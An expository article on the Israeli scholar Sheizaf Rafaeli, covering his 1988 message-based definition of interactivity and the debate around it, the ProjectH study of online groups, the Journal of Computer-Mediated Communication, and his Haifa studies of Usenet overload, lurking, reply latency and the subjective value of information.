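# Sheizaf Rafaeli: career and research on communication through computers

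## Education and the definition of interactivity, to 1988

Sheizaf Rafaeli, born in 1955, is an Israeli scholar of the internet and information systems. Information systems is the study of how people and organisations use computers to handle information, and universities usually teach it in their business schools. Most of Rafaeli's research concerns computer-mediated communication, which is communication between people through computers, such as email, discussion groups and chat. Other researchers know him best for a definition of interactivity that he published in 1988. Since 2020 he has been president of Shenkar, a college of engineering, design and art in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv.

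The idea of the computer as a medium was still fairly new when Rafaeli began. Bannon (1986), in *Computer mediated communication*, extended the study of human-computer interaction to what he called "human-computer-human interaction", in which the computer mediates between people, like the radio, the television and the telephone. Bannon could name few forerunners, one of whom was Douglas Engelbart, who had conceived a project on augmenting the human intellect at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1960s.

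Rafaeli earned a BA at the University of Haifa and an MA at Ohio State University, then a second MA and a doctorate at Stanford. According to *Prof. Sheizaf Rafaeli*, Shenkar college's biography of its president, Haifa and Ohio State both gave him awards for excellence, and he served on Stanford's faculty after his doctorate. The biography doesn't give his rank or the dates of the Stanford post, and it probably relies on information he supplied.

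### The 1988 chapter

"Interactivity: From New Media to Communication" appears on pages 110 to 134 of *Advancing Communication Science: Merging Mass and Interpersonal Processes*, which Robert Hawkins, John Wiemann and Suzanne Pingree edited for Sage. The book's subtitle refers to a division among communication scholars. Some studied newspapers and broadcasting, where one sender addresses a large audience that cannot easily answer, while others studied conversation. A computer bulletin board, where anyone can post and reply publicly, fitted neither specialty. In *'Interactivity'* (1998), a history of the concept, the media scholar Jens F. Jensen called such media "a kind of 'interpersonal mass media'" and thought the division was one reason researchers had overlooked them.

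Rafaeli began by complaining that interactivity was a popular word with intuitive appeal but "an underdefined concept" on which scholars hardly agreed. Jensen attributes part of the trouble to the parent word "interaction", which came from several disciplines. Sociologists use it to mean that two or more people adapt their behaviour to each other, while computer scientists use it for what happens when a person operates a machine. Leading researchers met at Seillac in France in 1979 to discuss the computing sense, and after a long debate the best they could agree on was "Interaction is a style of control". Control is hard to reconcile with mutual adaptation, yet someone who called a new medium interactive in the 1980s might have meant either.

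Several definitions of the period tied interactivity to the technology. A videodisc group in Nebraska graded discs in 1979 from level 0, which allowed only playback from start to finish, to level 3, where an external computer controlled the disc. Everett Rogers, a leading communication scholar, defined interactivity in 1986 as the capability of new communication systems to "talk back" to the user. He ranked technologies by it: press, radio, television and film at the low end, teletext (pages of text sent with the television signal) further up, and computer bulletin boards and teleconferencing near the top. Jensen objects that Rogers offered no explicit criteria for the ranking. Another problem is that any such ranking gives one score to every use of a medium, so a bulletin board on which forty people post notices and nobody answers scores the same as one that carries a month-long argument.

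Rafaeli looked for interactivity in messages rather than in equipment. Kozakov explains Rafaeli's reasoning in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Interactivity* (2008), a University of Alberta master's thesis that reproduces the chapter's definition and diagram. If interactivity is "quintessentially a communication concept", as Rafaeli maintained, it should apply wherever people communicate, from intimate face-to-face talk to the mass media, and a definition tied to one kind of equipment cannot cover that range. A medium may still set an upper bound on interactivity, remove barriers to it or provide conditions it needs. Rafaeli thought new media were special in their "capacity of enabling high interactivity", though people may leave that capacity unused.

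Rafaeli defines interactivity as the extent to which a message, from the third in a series onwards, takes account of how far "previous exchanges referred to even earlier transmissions". An interactive exchange therefore needs at least three messages, and the third must take account of both the second and how the second took up the first. Kozakov traces the idea of this third-order link to a 1983 work by Bretz; Rafaeli built a theory of computer-mediated interactivity on it, with a way to measure it. Outside communication research, InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, copied the definition word for word into its glossary.

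Rafaeli distinguished three levels:

- Two-way communication exists as soon as messages flow in both directions.
- Reactive communication requires in addition that later messages refer to earlier ones.
- Fully interactive communication requires that later messages also take account of the references which earlier messages made, whether of their content, their form or merely the fact that somebody made them.

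His diagram shows two people taking turns sending messages M1, M2, M3 and so on, with brackets showing what each message depends on. The two-way case has no brackets. In the reactive case, M3 is marked (M2) and M4 is marked (M3), so each message depends only on the one before it. In the interactive case, M3 is marked (M2/M1) and M4 is marked (M3/M2/M1), so messages depend on a longer history as the exchange goes on.

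### Three exchanges about a broken lift

Suppose two neighbours, Noa and Eli, email each other about the broken lift in their building. Eli sits on the residents' committee.

In the first version, Noa asks when the lift will run again, because her mother, who uses a wheelchair, is coming on Wednesday. Eli writes that the committee has raised the annual lift fee. Noa then writes that the lamp inside the lift flickers. This is two-way communication. Messages go both ways, and all of them concern the lift, but Noa's second email doesn't depend on anything that came before it.

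The second version opens with the same question from Noa. Eli replies that the engineer is coming on Thursday, and Noa asks at what time. This is reactive communication because her second email depends only on Eli's reply. A third neighbour who had seen only that reply could have written the same email without knowing that Noa had a mother or had asked a question.

The third version begins with the same two emails as the second, Noa's question about Wednesday and Eli's answer about Thursday. Noa then writes that Eli gave her the date but did not address her reason for asking. Thursday is a day too late for her mother, and she asks whether the committee could find somebody sooner. This exchange is fully interactive in Rafaeli's sense because Noa's second email depends on her first email, Eli's reply, and how the two relate.

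The second and third versions differ only in their last message. A reader who saw only the first two emails could not tell a reactive exchange from an interactive one, which is why the definition starts at the third message. All three versions use the same equipment, so they would all receive the same high score on Rogers's scale. The neighbours could also have produced any of the three with paper notes passed under a door.

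The interactive version is also the one in which the people quarrel. Interactivity in this sense does not depend on warmth or agreement, so a feud between two people can reach the highest level of interactivity.

Rafaeli treated the levels as regions on one continuous scale. He called full interactivity an "ideal type" that people might never quite reach, even face to face, and he accepted that communication through computers could be entirely non-interactive. To place an exchange on the scale, a researcher reads the transcript, marks which messages refer to which, and compares the number of linked messages with the total. *Networked Interactivity* (Rafaeli and Sudweeks, 1997) tested the idea on discussion groups and relabelled the levels as one-way, two-way (or reactive), and fully interactive.

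### The dispute over the definition

The chapter became one of the most cited works on interactivity, but it did not settle what interactivity is. In 2004 the communication scholar Erik Bucy, quoted by Kozakov, complained that after nearly three decades of study "we scarcely know what interactivity is, let alone what it does". Bucy wanted researchers to start by saying where interactivity resides. The three main candidates were the features of the medium, the exchange of messages, and the mind of the user. Rafaeli had chosen the exchange of messages, and supporters of the other two had reasons to think he was wrong.

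Researchers who locate interactivity in the medium, as Rogers did, point to a practical advantage. A website's features are the same for every visitor, so an experimenter can add one, hold the rest constant and observe what changes. Bucy and Chen-Chao Tao made a similar argument in 2007, defining interactivity as the technological attributes that make reciprocal communication possible and treating the user's perception as a separate variable. They objected to Rafaeli's view on the grounds that no evidence shows an exchange of messages to be an exchange of meaning, and that more messages may even have the opposite effect. The second objection does not apply to Rafaeli's measure, which does not rise with the number of messages; a hundred unrelated notices would score zero. The first is harder to answer. A researcher who reads Noa's last email can see that it refers to Eli's reply, but cannot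 tell from the transcript whether either of them understood the other.

The argument that interactivity lies in the user's mind rests on experiments and surveys, which Kozakov reviews. John Newhagen and colleagues found in 1995 that people may perceive a medium as interactive even when it has no interactive features. Sally McMillan found in 2000 that the number of interactive features on a website did not correlate with how interactive users judged it to be. In a 1999 study by Wu, people who perceived a website as more interactive also had a better opinion of it. McMillan's finding is stronger evidence against Rogers's view than against Rafaeli's, because she compared perceptions with features, not with chains of messages. Wu's finding is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who already like a site may well rate it as more interactive for that reason.

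In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television presenters look into the camera and make small talk, giving viewers the illusion of a conversation, although the presenter cannot respond to anything the viewer does. If interactivity is whatever people perceive as interactive, a viewer who feels personally addressed is having an interactive experience. By Rafaeli's definition, however, the broadcast does not reach even the two-way level, because the viewer has sent no message.

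Spiro Kiousis (2002), in *Interactivity*, found the existing definitions badly scattered and tried to combine them. Kiousis proposed that interactivity is both a property of media and a psychological one, varying with the technology, the situation and people's perceptions. This definition covers nearly everything the rival schools care about, but it also means that two researchers can report a rise in interactivity after measuring quite different things.

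Other critics noted that the message-based definition suits two people in conversation better than one person using a database, and that much of what people do with computers is searching, choosing and buying, with no wish to converse. Jensen extended the definition to machines. He took it as a measure of how well a medium responds to its user, and concluded that the medium must store information about the user and adjust to it, which led him to artificial intelligence. Such a concept can be built from Rafaeli's, but it is not the one Rafaeli described. In the emails about the lift, Noa remembers what she asked, and the mail system only has to deliver the messages.

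Kozakov's own main objection is that Rafaeli's definition provides no mechanism by which interactive exchanges would affect what people learn, buy or believe, because Rafaeli deliberately left out both the features of the medium and the experience of the user. Scholars took up interactivity because they hoped to predict those effects.

Nearly twenty years after the original chapter, Rafaeli replied to much of this in *Assessing interactivity in computer-mediated research* (2007), written with Yaron Ariel for *The Oxford Handbook of Internet Psychology*. Rafaeli and Ariel still held that interactivity is not peculiar to computers. They argued that researchers who confine it to new media make it hard to compare those media with older or later ones. They also insisted on a single dimension, though many authors had split interactivity into several, such as the direction of communication and the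 user's degree of control. A single scale makes comparison simpler, because it can include both a correspondence by letter and a thread in an online forum. But it does not explain why a telephone call should count as more interactive than a database search when people use the two for such different purposes, a question Jensen had already raised about a different one-dimensional scale.

The newer part of the reply was a distinction between expected, actual and perceived interactivity. Noa may write to Eli expecting a proper answer. Their emails show how far each message took account of the earlier ones. Afterwards, Noa may or may not feel that Eli listened. A researcher can measure each kind of interactivity separately and study how they are connected. Rafaeli and Ariel arranged them in a model that runs from influences on the user, through expectations and actual use, to outcomes, and then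 to outcomes as the user perceives them. The model includes perception but keeps the message chain as the measure of what actually happened.

They conceded that the message-based model "does not relate to antecedents or implications of" the exchange. Their new model puts something before the exchange and something after it, which is an advance, though Kozakov complains that they explain it in a single paragraph. The model also gives an order of events without explaining why one leads to the next. The schools did not converge afterwards. In *(R)Evolution of Perspectives on Interactivity*, an article submitted in 2016, Oblak Črnič and Jontes still sorted research on the subject by whether it centred on communication and media or on the audience.

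## The Hebrew University and early research on online groups, 1980s to 1997

Rafaeli finished his Stanford doctorate in 1985 and later joined the School of Business Administration at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he created and headed the information systems area. Shenkar's biography gives no dates for the post, but he was an assistant professor there in March 1992. Between 1992 and 1994 he ran a project with Fay Sudweeks, whose doctoral thesis, *Development and Leadership in Computer-Mediated Collaborative Groups* (2004), describes him as an associate professor and head of the Information Systems Division at the time. A 1997 article by Rafaeli and Sudweeks still lists him at the Hebrew University, and the website Edge dates his research centre at Haifa from 1998.

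Rafaeli's 1988 chapter explained how to tell whether an exchange is interactive, but not why people bother to post. He had already surveyed the users of a single public bulletin board for *The Electronic Bulletin Board* (1986). *The Electronic Bulletin Board* reported quite extensive use and argued that researchers should find out what people wanted from the medium before assuming that it had large effects, good or bad. Because a survey of one board cannot show why some boards flourish and others fail, his next study compared more than a hundred.

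### Why people contribute to a bulletin board

A bulletin board of this period was a computer that people dialled over the telephone with a modem. Callers could read and post messages, download files left by others, and upload their own. Between ten and thirty thousand boards operated in North America in the early 1990s, many of them closed to outsiders.

Rafaeli and LaRose (1993), in *Electronic Bulletin Boards and "Public Goods" Explanations of Collaborative Mass Media*, treated the open boards as public goods. People can use a public good whether or not they helped to provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A file on an open board fits this description because it is still there after a caller copies it. The telephone line does not fit, since one caller keeps others out, so most operators limited the length of calls. A caller who thinks only of personal benefit will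 therefore take files and contribute nothing, and if everyone did this, there would soon be no files to take.

Two existing theories dealt with this problem. B. K. Thorn and Terry Connolly had run laboratory experiments in which groups of four or eight people could add information to a shared store. People contributed less when contributing cost more, the information seemed less valuable, the benefits were uneven, or the group was larger. M. Lynne Markus had developed a theory of critical mass, the point at which a medium has enough users to be worth joining. After that point, each new user makes it more attractive to the next. The telephone is the usual example, since the first subscriber has nobody to call. Markus expected a medium to spread more easily if it required little of its users and if they differed in their interests and resources. Larger communities tend to be more varied, so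 under her theory size should help a medium spread, whereas Thorn and Connolly expected it to discourage contributions.

*Electronic Bulletin Boards and "Public Goods" Explanations of Collaborative Mass Media*, a draft dated March 1992 (Rafaeli and LaRose, 1992), describes the survey in detail, and the abstract of the published article reports the same main findings. The researchers compiled a list of 4,800 public boards and drew 500 at random. They dialled the boards, mostly late at night, and uploaded a questionnaire for each operator. They delivered 293 questionnaires; the other numbers were disconnected, busy or otherwise unusable. They received 126 valid replies from 45 states.

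The average board was three and a half years old and had almost 900 different callers, of whom 18 per cent called at least once a week. Operators sorted their users into "givers", "exchangers" and "takers". The median operator classed half of their users as takers, yet on average 38 per cent of file transfers were uploads.

Rafaeli and LaRose measured each board's success in four ways: the share of file transfers that were uploads, the share of callers who called weekly, the age of the board, and the number of calls. They correlated these measures with several characteristics of the boards, including the three in the table. Symmetry is the percentage of users whom the operator described as givers or exchangers, and diversity is the percentage of content unrelated to computers. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

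| Measure of success | Symmetry | Diversity | Number of callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads as a share of transfers | 0.22* | 0.27* | −0.07 |
| Weekly callers as a share of all callers | 0.30* | −0.04 | −0.33* |
| Age of the board | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.40* |
| Number of calls | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.27* |

*Statistically significant.

Operators of 41 per cent of the boards required users to upload files in some proportion to their downloads, but those boards did not receive a significantly larger share of uploads. Time limits and fees had no significant relation to uploading either. Boards received more uploads when their content was varied and when more of their users contributed.

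These relations are weak. A correlation of 0.27 means that diversity accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in uploading. The symmetry result is also less reliable because the same operator estimated the uploads and decided who counted as a giver, and an operator who saw many uploads would naturally call more users givers. Rafaeli and LaRose pointed out that the negative relation between size and weekly calling, which seems to contradict Markus, is partly arithmetical, because the number of callers is also the denominator of the weekly share.

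They also noted that they had surveyed only boards that were still running. A board that never attracted enough users would have closed before anyone could survey it, so critical mass might matter a great deal even if the data show little sign of it. In the published abstract, they claim only "limited support" for Thorn and Connolly's theory. Their finding that forcing people to upload was not associated with more uploading is better supported.

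### ProjectH

On 25 May 1992 David Levine posted "Levine's Law" to CMC-L, a mailing list about computer-mediated communication. His theory was that people with too much time and little of interest to say drive busy, more interesting people out of electronic discussions. Within days other subscribers were planning a study of online groups, and those who did not want to take part were complaining about the volume of mail. Most respondents to a poll wanted to keep the planning on CMC-L, but the organisers moved it to a separate list. It was the eighth such list that its host had funded, hence the H in the project's name.

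Rafaeli and Sudweeks, then a student at the University of Sydney, coordinated the project and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. The number of members varied, but 143 people took part consistently, and most of them had never met. Their first dispute was over ethics. Some regarded a message to a public list as a public document, while others thought its author expected a limited audience and should be asked for consent. After 206 messages in two weeks, they had not agreed. The argument turned personal, and people began posting their degrees. One coordinator calmed things down by claiming "the longest, reddest, and prettiest beard in cyberspace". This was presumably Rafaeli, since the message began with "shalom".

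The coordinators then changed how the group made decisions. When a discussion stalled, three to ten volunteers who disagreed with one another formed a committee and drafted a compromise, and the whole group usually had a week to object. Members accepted every committee proposal without revision except the ethics policy, which went through four drafts. Rafaeli and Sudweeks insisted on consensus until the members seemed about to vote on whether to hold a vote, and then agreed to one. The policy, which passed by 38 votes to 3, allowed the group to count features of publicly available messages without asking the writers for consent. Sudweeks acknowledges that only about a third of the members voted for it, and that nobody knows whether the rest were persuaded or had lost interest.

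Members also disagreed about sampling. Some wanted to draw groups at random from all the networks together, while others wanted to divide the groups into many categories first. They compromised by drawing twenty groups at random from each of three networks: BITNet, which linked universities; Usenet, a worldwide system of newsgroups; and CompuServe, a commercial service. The researchers excluded groups in foreign languages, announcement lists, product-support groups and groups with very little traffic, which left 2,987 of the 5,690 groups. They took 100 messages from each selected group, beginning on a Monday in March 1993. The groups' subjects ranged from bonsai and folk dancing to the programming language COBOL.

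Volunteers coded every message on 46 variables, such as whether it contained humour or referred to an earlier message. To measure agreement between coders, the group gave each batch to two people working separately and compared the results, because there was no accepted standard for this material that coders could be trained to match. Coders were not supposed to discuss difficult cases, since that would have made their agreement look better than it was. Instead, they sent questions to a committee of twelve "oracles", who answered without telling them which code to choose.

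The plan proved too ambitious for volunteers. Of the 73 people who offered to code, 33 did so, and they completed 30 of the 60 groups. Two people coded the full batch for only ten of those groups, so agreement between coders could be checked for a third of the 3,000 different messages in the finished batches. The coders also worked at very different speeds. One spent 6 hours on a batch, while another spent 50 hours on the same one. The researchers had chosen the original 60 groups at random, but which 30 they finished depended partly on which volunteers had time, so the finished groups represent the networks less reliably than planned.

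### How interactive messages differed

Rafaeli and Sudweeks used the database to ask "What makes computer-mediated groups tick and/or stick?" Following the 1988 definition, they classed each message as one-way, reactive or interactive by how it related to earlier ones. They published the results as "Networked Interactivity" in 1997 and returned to them in a chapter of *Network and Netplay* (1998). They edited that book, a collection of ProjectH studies, with Margaret McLaughlin of the University of Southern California.

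According to Sudweeks' summary, interactive messages were more humorous and opinionated than the others, contained more self-disclosure, and were more likely to express agreement. Across the sample, Rafaeli and Sudweeks found less confrontation than popular accounts of the internet suggested, and more helpful and sociable talk than competition.

People can agree only with something already said, so a message expressing agreement will nearly always refer to an earlier one. This helps to explain why one-way messages contained little agreement, but not why interactive messages contained more of it than reactive ones. Humour and self-disclosure have no such built-in connection with earlier messages, so the results for them are more informative.

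Rafaeli and Sudweeks concluded that interactive exchanges carry "a social, binding force". An analysis of message content cannot establish this causal claim. A long interactive exchange might put people at ease, so that they joke and talk about themselves, but a joke or a confession might equally draw replies and so produce the exchange. Or neither may cause the other, because members who have known each other for years may both joke more and remember more of what everyone said. Message length could also matter, since a long message has more room for a joke and for a reference to earlier messages. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by varying one feature and holding the others constant, but the ProjectH coders had only messages that people had already written.

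Other work on the same database complicates the idea of a binding force. Sudweeks and Michael Berthold used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to find what was typical of messages that started or continued longer discussions. These messages tended to be factual and of medium length, to address someone, and to contain no questions or emoticons. Interactive messages, by contrast, were funnier and more personal.

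The transcripts also leave out lurkers, who read but do not post, and anyone who had already left. ProjectH therefore could not properly test the law that had prompted it. Levine claimed that bores drive busy people away, but a single batch of 100 messages contains no record of who used to be there.

*Network and Netplay* included studies of other features of online talk. Diane Witmer found that few people used emoticons and similar marks to express emotion, and that those who did were mainly women. Edward Mabry, studying hostile messages, found that writers structured their messages less carefully as they became more emotional. Times Higher Education expected "long-time netheads" to be pleased that academics had at last confirmed what they saw every day.

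### The Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication

ProjectH also helped bring about the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, which Rafaeli founded with McLaughlin as a joint project of her university's Annenberg School for Communication and his division in Jerusalem. In *Announcing the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, McLaughlin (1994) complained that research on the subject was "scattered across a dozen disciplines and as many outlets". The journal would bring it together, and referees would assess each article before publication.

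In 1994 refereed journals normally appeared on paper, and Mosaic, the graphical browser that did much to popularise the web, had come out only the year before. Publishing online let the editors offer what print could not, such as sound and video clips, links to archived data, and a page for readers' comments. They also wanted the journal to be free to read. Peer review mattered even more online because anybody could put a paper on the web, and readers needed some way to know that other scholars had examined it.

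Accounts differ on when the journal began. Shenkar's biography says 1994, when the editors announced it and hoped to publish the first issue that November, but the issue came out later than planned. The *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*'s own history, *About the journal*, dates continuous publication from June 1995, and a library catalogue gives the same month for volume 1, number 1. The two schools each put the journal on their own server, in slightly different versions.

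In 1996 the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* (JCMC) published a joint issue with the long-established *Journal of Communication*. John Newhagen and Rafaeli opened it by discussing why communication researchers should study the internet. They picked out five of its qualities: multimedia, hypertext, packet switching (sending data in small pieces that can travel by different routes), synchronicity and interactivity. Walther, Gay and Hancock (2005) later organised a review of the field around this list. JCMC became an official journal of the International Communication Association in 2004.

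## The University of Haifa and the Center for Internet Research, from 1998

Rafaeli moved from Jerusalem to the University of Haifa, where he had earned his first degree, and founded the Center for the Study of the Information Society, or InfoSoc. Edge dates the center to 1998, but the University of Haifa's profile of his work, *Leveraging Data Science Tools to Bridge Digital Gaps and Improve Our World*, gives 1999.

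It is also unclear whether there was one centre or two. Edge treats InfoSoc and the Center for Internet Research as two names for the same body, while Shenkar's biography lists them separately. A press release in San Diego Jewish World, *University of Haifa establishes center for study of the internet*, also suggests two. It names Rafaeli, who was already directing InfoSoc, as head of a new Sagy Center for the Study of the Internet, funded by the entrepreneurs Ami and Teddy Sagy. ISRAEL21c's *New center for Internet study at Haifa U* reported that the new centre would combine computer science with history, law, psychology and other fields. Rafaeli was still director of the Center for Internet Research in August 2018, when Calcalist's *Israel's Tribal Web Campfire* (2018) reported his comments on a study of Israelis' internet use.

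He also ran the university's management school from 2005 until either 2011, according to Edge, or 2012, according to the University of Haifa. An article he published in late 2006 lists him as its head, which fits a start in 2005 but doesn't rule out one as late as October 2006. According to Shenkar's biography and edX's *Sheizaf Rafaeli*, he served two terms. Shenkar calls the school the Faculty of Management and credits him with co-founding two departments.

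Volunteers had coded messages by hand for ProjectH. In their largest studies at Haifa, Rafaeli and his colleagues used programs to extract simpler features, such as a message's length or timestamp, from far larger records. This let them compare hundreds of groups at once, though they could no longer tell whether a message was funny or friendly.

### Overload in Usenet newsgroups

Information overload is the state in which more messages arrive than a person can process. Jones, Ravid and Rafaeli (2004), in *Information Overload and the Message Dynamics of Online Interaction Spaces*, asked whether it changes how a whole group talks. An overloaded person can ignore some messages, write simpler replies or leave. If thousands of people do this, the effects should show up in the group's messages. The researchers made three predictions about overloaded groups:

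- Replies become shorter as more people take part.
- Short messages are more likely than long ones to get a reply.
- Busier groups keep fewer of their participants.

Rafaeli and his colleagues collected 2.65 million messages that people had posted to 600 Usenet newsgroups between August 1999 and February 2000. The links recorded in Usenet messages were unreliable, so their program identified replies by signs such as "re:" in the subject line and quoted text in the body. It classed 78 per cent of the messages as replies. Human reviewers checked 600 of these and agreed with the program every time.

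The first prediction received the weakest support. Replies averaged 209 words in the quarter of the sample with the fewest people replying, and 183 in the quarter with the most. Jones and colleagues did not trust this comparison because a few enormous messages can distort a small group's average, so they ranked about 1.5 million individual replies by length and looked for a relation with the group's activity. Busier groups did have shorter replies, but with that many messages even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Their published statistics imply that the whole model, which also included the group's subject area and the reply's position in the discussion, explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in ranked length.

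The second prediction fit the data better. Of 593,019 messages that opened a new subject, 43 per cent started a discussion. These averaged 145 words, against 319 for those that nobody answered. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how busy the group was, whether it had a moderator, and whether the writer had sent the message to several groups at once. Their model classified 64 per cent of the messages correctly, whereas always predicting "no reply" would have been right for 57 per cent.

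To test the third prediction, they calculated the share of each month's posters who had also posted the month before. This share was only 11.5 per cent overall, and it was lower in busier groups. The correlation between a group's activity and its stability was −0.43. It was −0.47 among the busiest third of groups, so a few tiny groups did not produce the result.

Jones and colleagues never measured overload itself. They assumed that many newsgroups were already close to the limit of what their members could handle, because that limit was what they hoped to demonstrate. Each result also has a more ordinary explanation. Lists of frequently asked questions are long and need no answer, while requests for help are usually short and need one. A large group may attract more people who ask one question, get an answer and never return, which produces high turnover without overloading anyone. The researchers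 acknowledged that they had not ruled out other explanations. Doing so would have required knowing how much each person was reading before leaving.

This study came closer than ProjectH to testing Levine's Law, the claim that bores drive busy people out of online discussions, because its records show who stopped posting, though not who the bores were.

### Lurkers

Some of the people who stopped posting may have kept reading as lurkers, who are often the great majority of an online group's members. Rafaeli, Ravid and Soroka (2004) asked in *De-lurking in virtual communities* what makes a lurker start to post.

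Lurkers are hard to study because they post no messages and often hide their identity, so researchers cannot easily approach them. Some researchers have interviewed members about why they stay quiet, while others have searched a site's usage logs for people who read without writing. But people who agree to an interview about their silence may not be typical lurkers, and usage logs don't show why someone doesn't post.

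Lurking may depend on the person or on the situation. A shy person might lurk everywhere, while someone else might post daily in one group and never in another. Rafaeli, Ravid and Soroka concentrated on the situation, particularly on social and cultural capital. Social capital is what people can draw on through their ties with others. Cultural capital, associated with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, is the knowledge and familiarity that let someone feel at home in a setting. A newcomer to a group has little of either. To measure both, the researchers represented members' activities as a communication network. They could then compare members' positions in the network with their reading and posting, instead of relying on what people said about themselves.

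It is hard to tell cause from effect. Someone with ties in a group may find it easier to post, but people also form ties by posting. Looking only at what happened before a member's first message helps but doesn't settle the matter. Members who read for months before they write may have been more interested from the start, and their interest could explain both the reading and the writing. This matters to someone running a group, because introducing newcomers to the group's habits should help if familiarity leads people to post, but may achieve nothing if interest does.

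Rafaeli, Ravid and Soroka considered active participation crucial to a group's survival, but the Usenet study suggests that a group can have too much of it. If every lurker in a large newsgroup began to post, readers would have far more messages to get through, and some would leave, according to the overload theory. A small forum with few messages would gain more from persuading its lurkers to write.

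### How long before no answer means silence

Response latency is the time between a message and its reply. Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2006), in *Pauses and Response Latencies*, measured it in three settings. The first was the email of 144 employees of Enron, an energy company whose records US regulators had published during an investigation. The second was a university's online course forums, and the third was Google Answers, a website where people named a price for an answer and approved researchers competed to supply it.

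| Source | Replies | Average latency | Replies within the average | Replies within ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 15,815 | 28.8 hours | 86% | 97% |
| University forums | 115,416 | 23.5 hours | 80% | 99% |
| Google Answers | 40,072 | 1.6 hours | 84% | 97% |

More than 80 per cent of replies can be faster than average because a few very slow replies raise the average a great deal. If nine people answer in one hour and a tenth takes 31 hours, the average is four hours, and nine of the ten answered faster than that.

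In all three places the number of replies fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the delay divided the number of replies by about the same amount. For the Enron email, about a hundredth as many replies came on the tenth day as on the first. Kalman and colleagues judged the fit by plotting delay and frequency on logarithmic scales and checking how close the points came to a straight line. This is a fairly weak test, because other lopsided distributions can look almost straight on such a graph.

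The figures for replies that took more than ten times the average wait are less surprising than they look. In any set of waiting times, at most 10 per cent can exceed ten times the average, because any more would raise the average itself. In the data, 1 to 3 per cent did. It is more useful to compare the correspondents with people who are equally likely to reply in any hour, however long the message has been waiting. Such people would send 63 per cent of their replies within the average time and only about one in 22,000 after ten times the average. Real correspondents sent more quick replies than this, but also far more very late ones.

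The pattern also appeared in individuals' replies, so it was not just a product of mixing fast and slow people. Kalman and colleagues looked separately at the 74 Enron employees with more than 50 replies each. Seventy of them sent at least 70 per cent of their replies within their own average reply time, and all 74 sent at least 96 per cent within ten times that average.

The researchers derived a rule from this. If no reply has come after ten times the average latency, the other person has gone silent, and one can be more than 95 per cent confident that no reply will come. This limit adjusts to the setting, whereas a fixed limit, such as a week, would be too long for Google Answers and perhaps too short for letters.

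Suppose people in an office take a day on average to answer email, and someone has waited ten days for a reply. The Enron figures suggest that about 3 per cent of replies take longer than that. The researchers counted only messages that eventually got a reply, and the person waiting doesn't know whether theirs will, so 3 per cent is not the chance of a reply.

The answer therefore depends on how many messages ever get a reply. If people eventually answer 500 of 1,000 emails, 15 of those replies will take more than ten days. On the tenth day, 515 emails are still unanswered and 15 of them will get a reply, so the chance of a reply is about 3 per cent. If people answer 800, 224 emails are still unanswered on the tenth day and 24 of them will get a reply, which raises the chance to about 11 per cent. If they answer 950, the chance is about 36 per cent, and if they answer all 1,000, a reply is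 certain. With these figures, the 95 per cent claim holds only where people answer fewer than about 64 per cent of their messages.

### Why people answer quickly or not at all

Kalman and colleagues offered several explanations for the pattern, including overload, which leads people to answer a message at once or put it aside and rarely return to it. In the Enron data, employees who sent more replies also sent a larger share of them within a day, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers also pointed to Google Answers, where people answered much faster because they were paid. That shows the effect of money and competition more clearly than the effect of overload.

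Another explanation was that a quick reply shows care, in a medium with few other ways to show it. Late repliers seemed to know this, since many apologised. One Enron employee joked that three weeks was "pretty good for me". Some late replies did not answer the original email. One person replied to an email from their mother after 109 days to ask for her work number, probably to save typing her address.

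The delays might also reflect how often people log in. Other researchers had found that the gaps between a person's visits to a news website followed a power law, and that these gaps could explain how long it was before people read a story. Kalman and colleagues had no login records to test whether the same was true of replies.

They also compared email with speech. Joseph Jaffe and Stanley Feldstein had published measurements of conversational pauses in 1970, and Kalman and colleagues recovered the numbers by scanning a graph from the book. In a 50-minute dialogue, one speaker's pauses averaged just under a second. Between 70 and 80 per cent were shorter than the average, and none lasted ten times as long. The researchers concluded that computers had extended ordinary conversation without changing its basic rhythm. But many human activities produce this pattern of mostly short intervals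 and a few long ones, and one speaker's pauses are weak evidence for a universal rule.

### What people will pay for information

On Google Answers, people set a price for an answer before seeing it. Rafaeli and Daphne Raban, who also worked on the study of response latency, had already examined such prices in the laboratory. They wanted to measure the subjective value of information, meaning what a person will pay for it or accept to give it up, regardless of its measurable benefit.

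Economists had found that these two prices differ for ordinary goods. People demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and let everyone trade. The people who wanted a mug most were as likely to be without one as to have one, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did, because owners asked much more than the others would pay.

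Information differs from a mug in that a buyer can't fully inspect it without learning it, and a seller can often keep a copy. Rafaeli and Raban (2003), in *Experimental Investigation of the Subjective Value of Information in Trading*, tested whether the endowment effect still appears when people trade information. Thirty-one people played a computer game in which they managed a business and could buy or sell information. The researchers designed the bidding so that players did best by stating their true price. In ordinary haggling, sellers ask for more than they would accept and buyers offer less than they would pay, which would have produced a gap between the prices even without an endowment effect.

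Players valued information they owned much more than information they did not own, and the ratio between the two prices was similar to that for ordinary market goods. In a follow-up, *The Subjective Value of Information*, Rafaeli and Raban put the ratio at about three for an exclusive original and about two for a copy. If a typical buyer would pay 10 shekels for an original, a typical owner would want about 30, and they would not trade. It made no difference whether the information came as content or as an expert's advice. In *The effect of source nature and status on the subjective value of information* (2006), Raban and Rafaeli found the endowment effect again with 294 players, who set prices and stock levels and could trade weather information that might affect demand.

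The usual explanation of the endowment effect is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it. Rafaeli and Raban preferred an explanation based on risk aversion. Their players were keen to buy information as well as reluctant to sell it, although using it did not measurably raise their profits. Loss aversion explains the reluctance to sell but not the eagerness to buy. People who dislike uncertainty and think that information reduces it have a reason both to buy information and to keep it.

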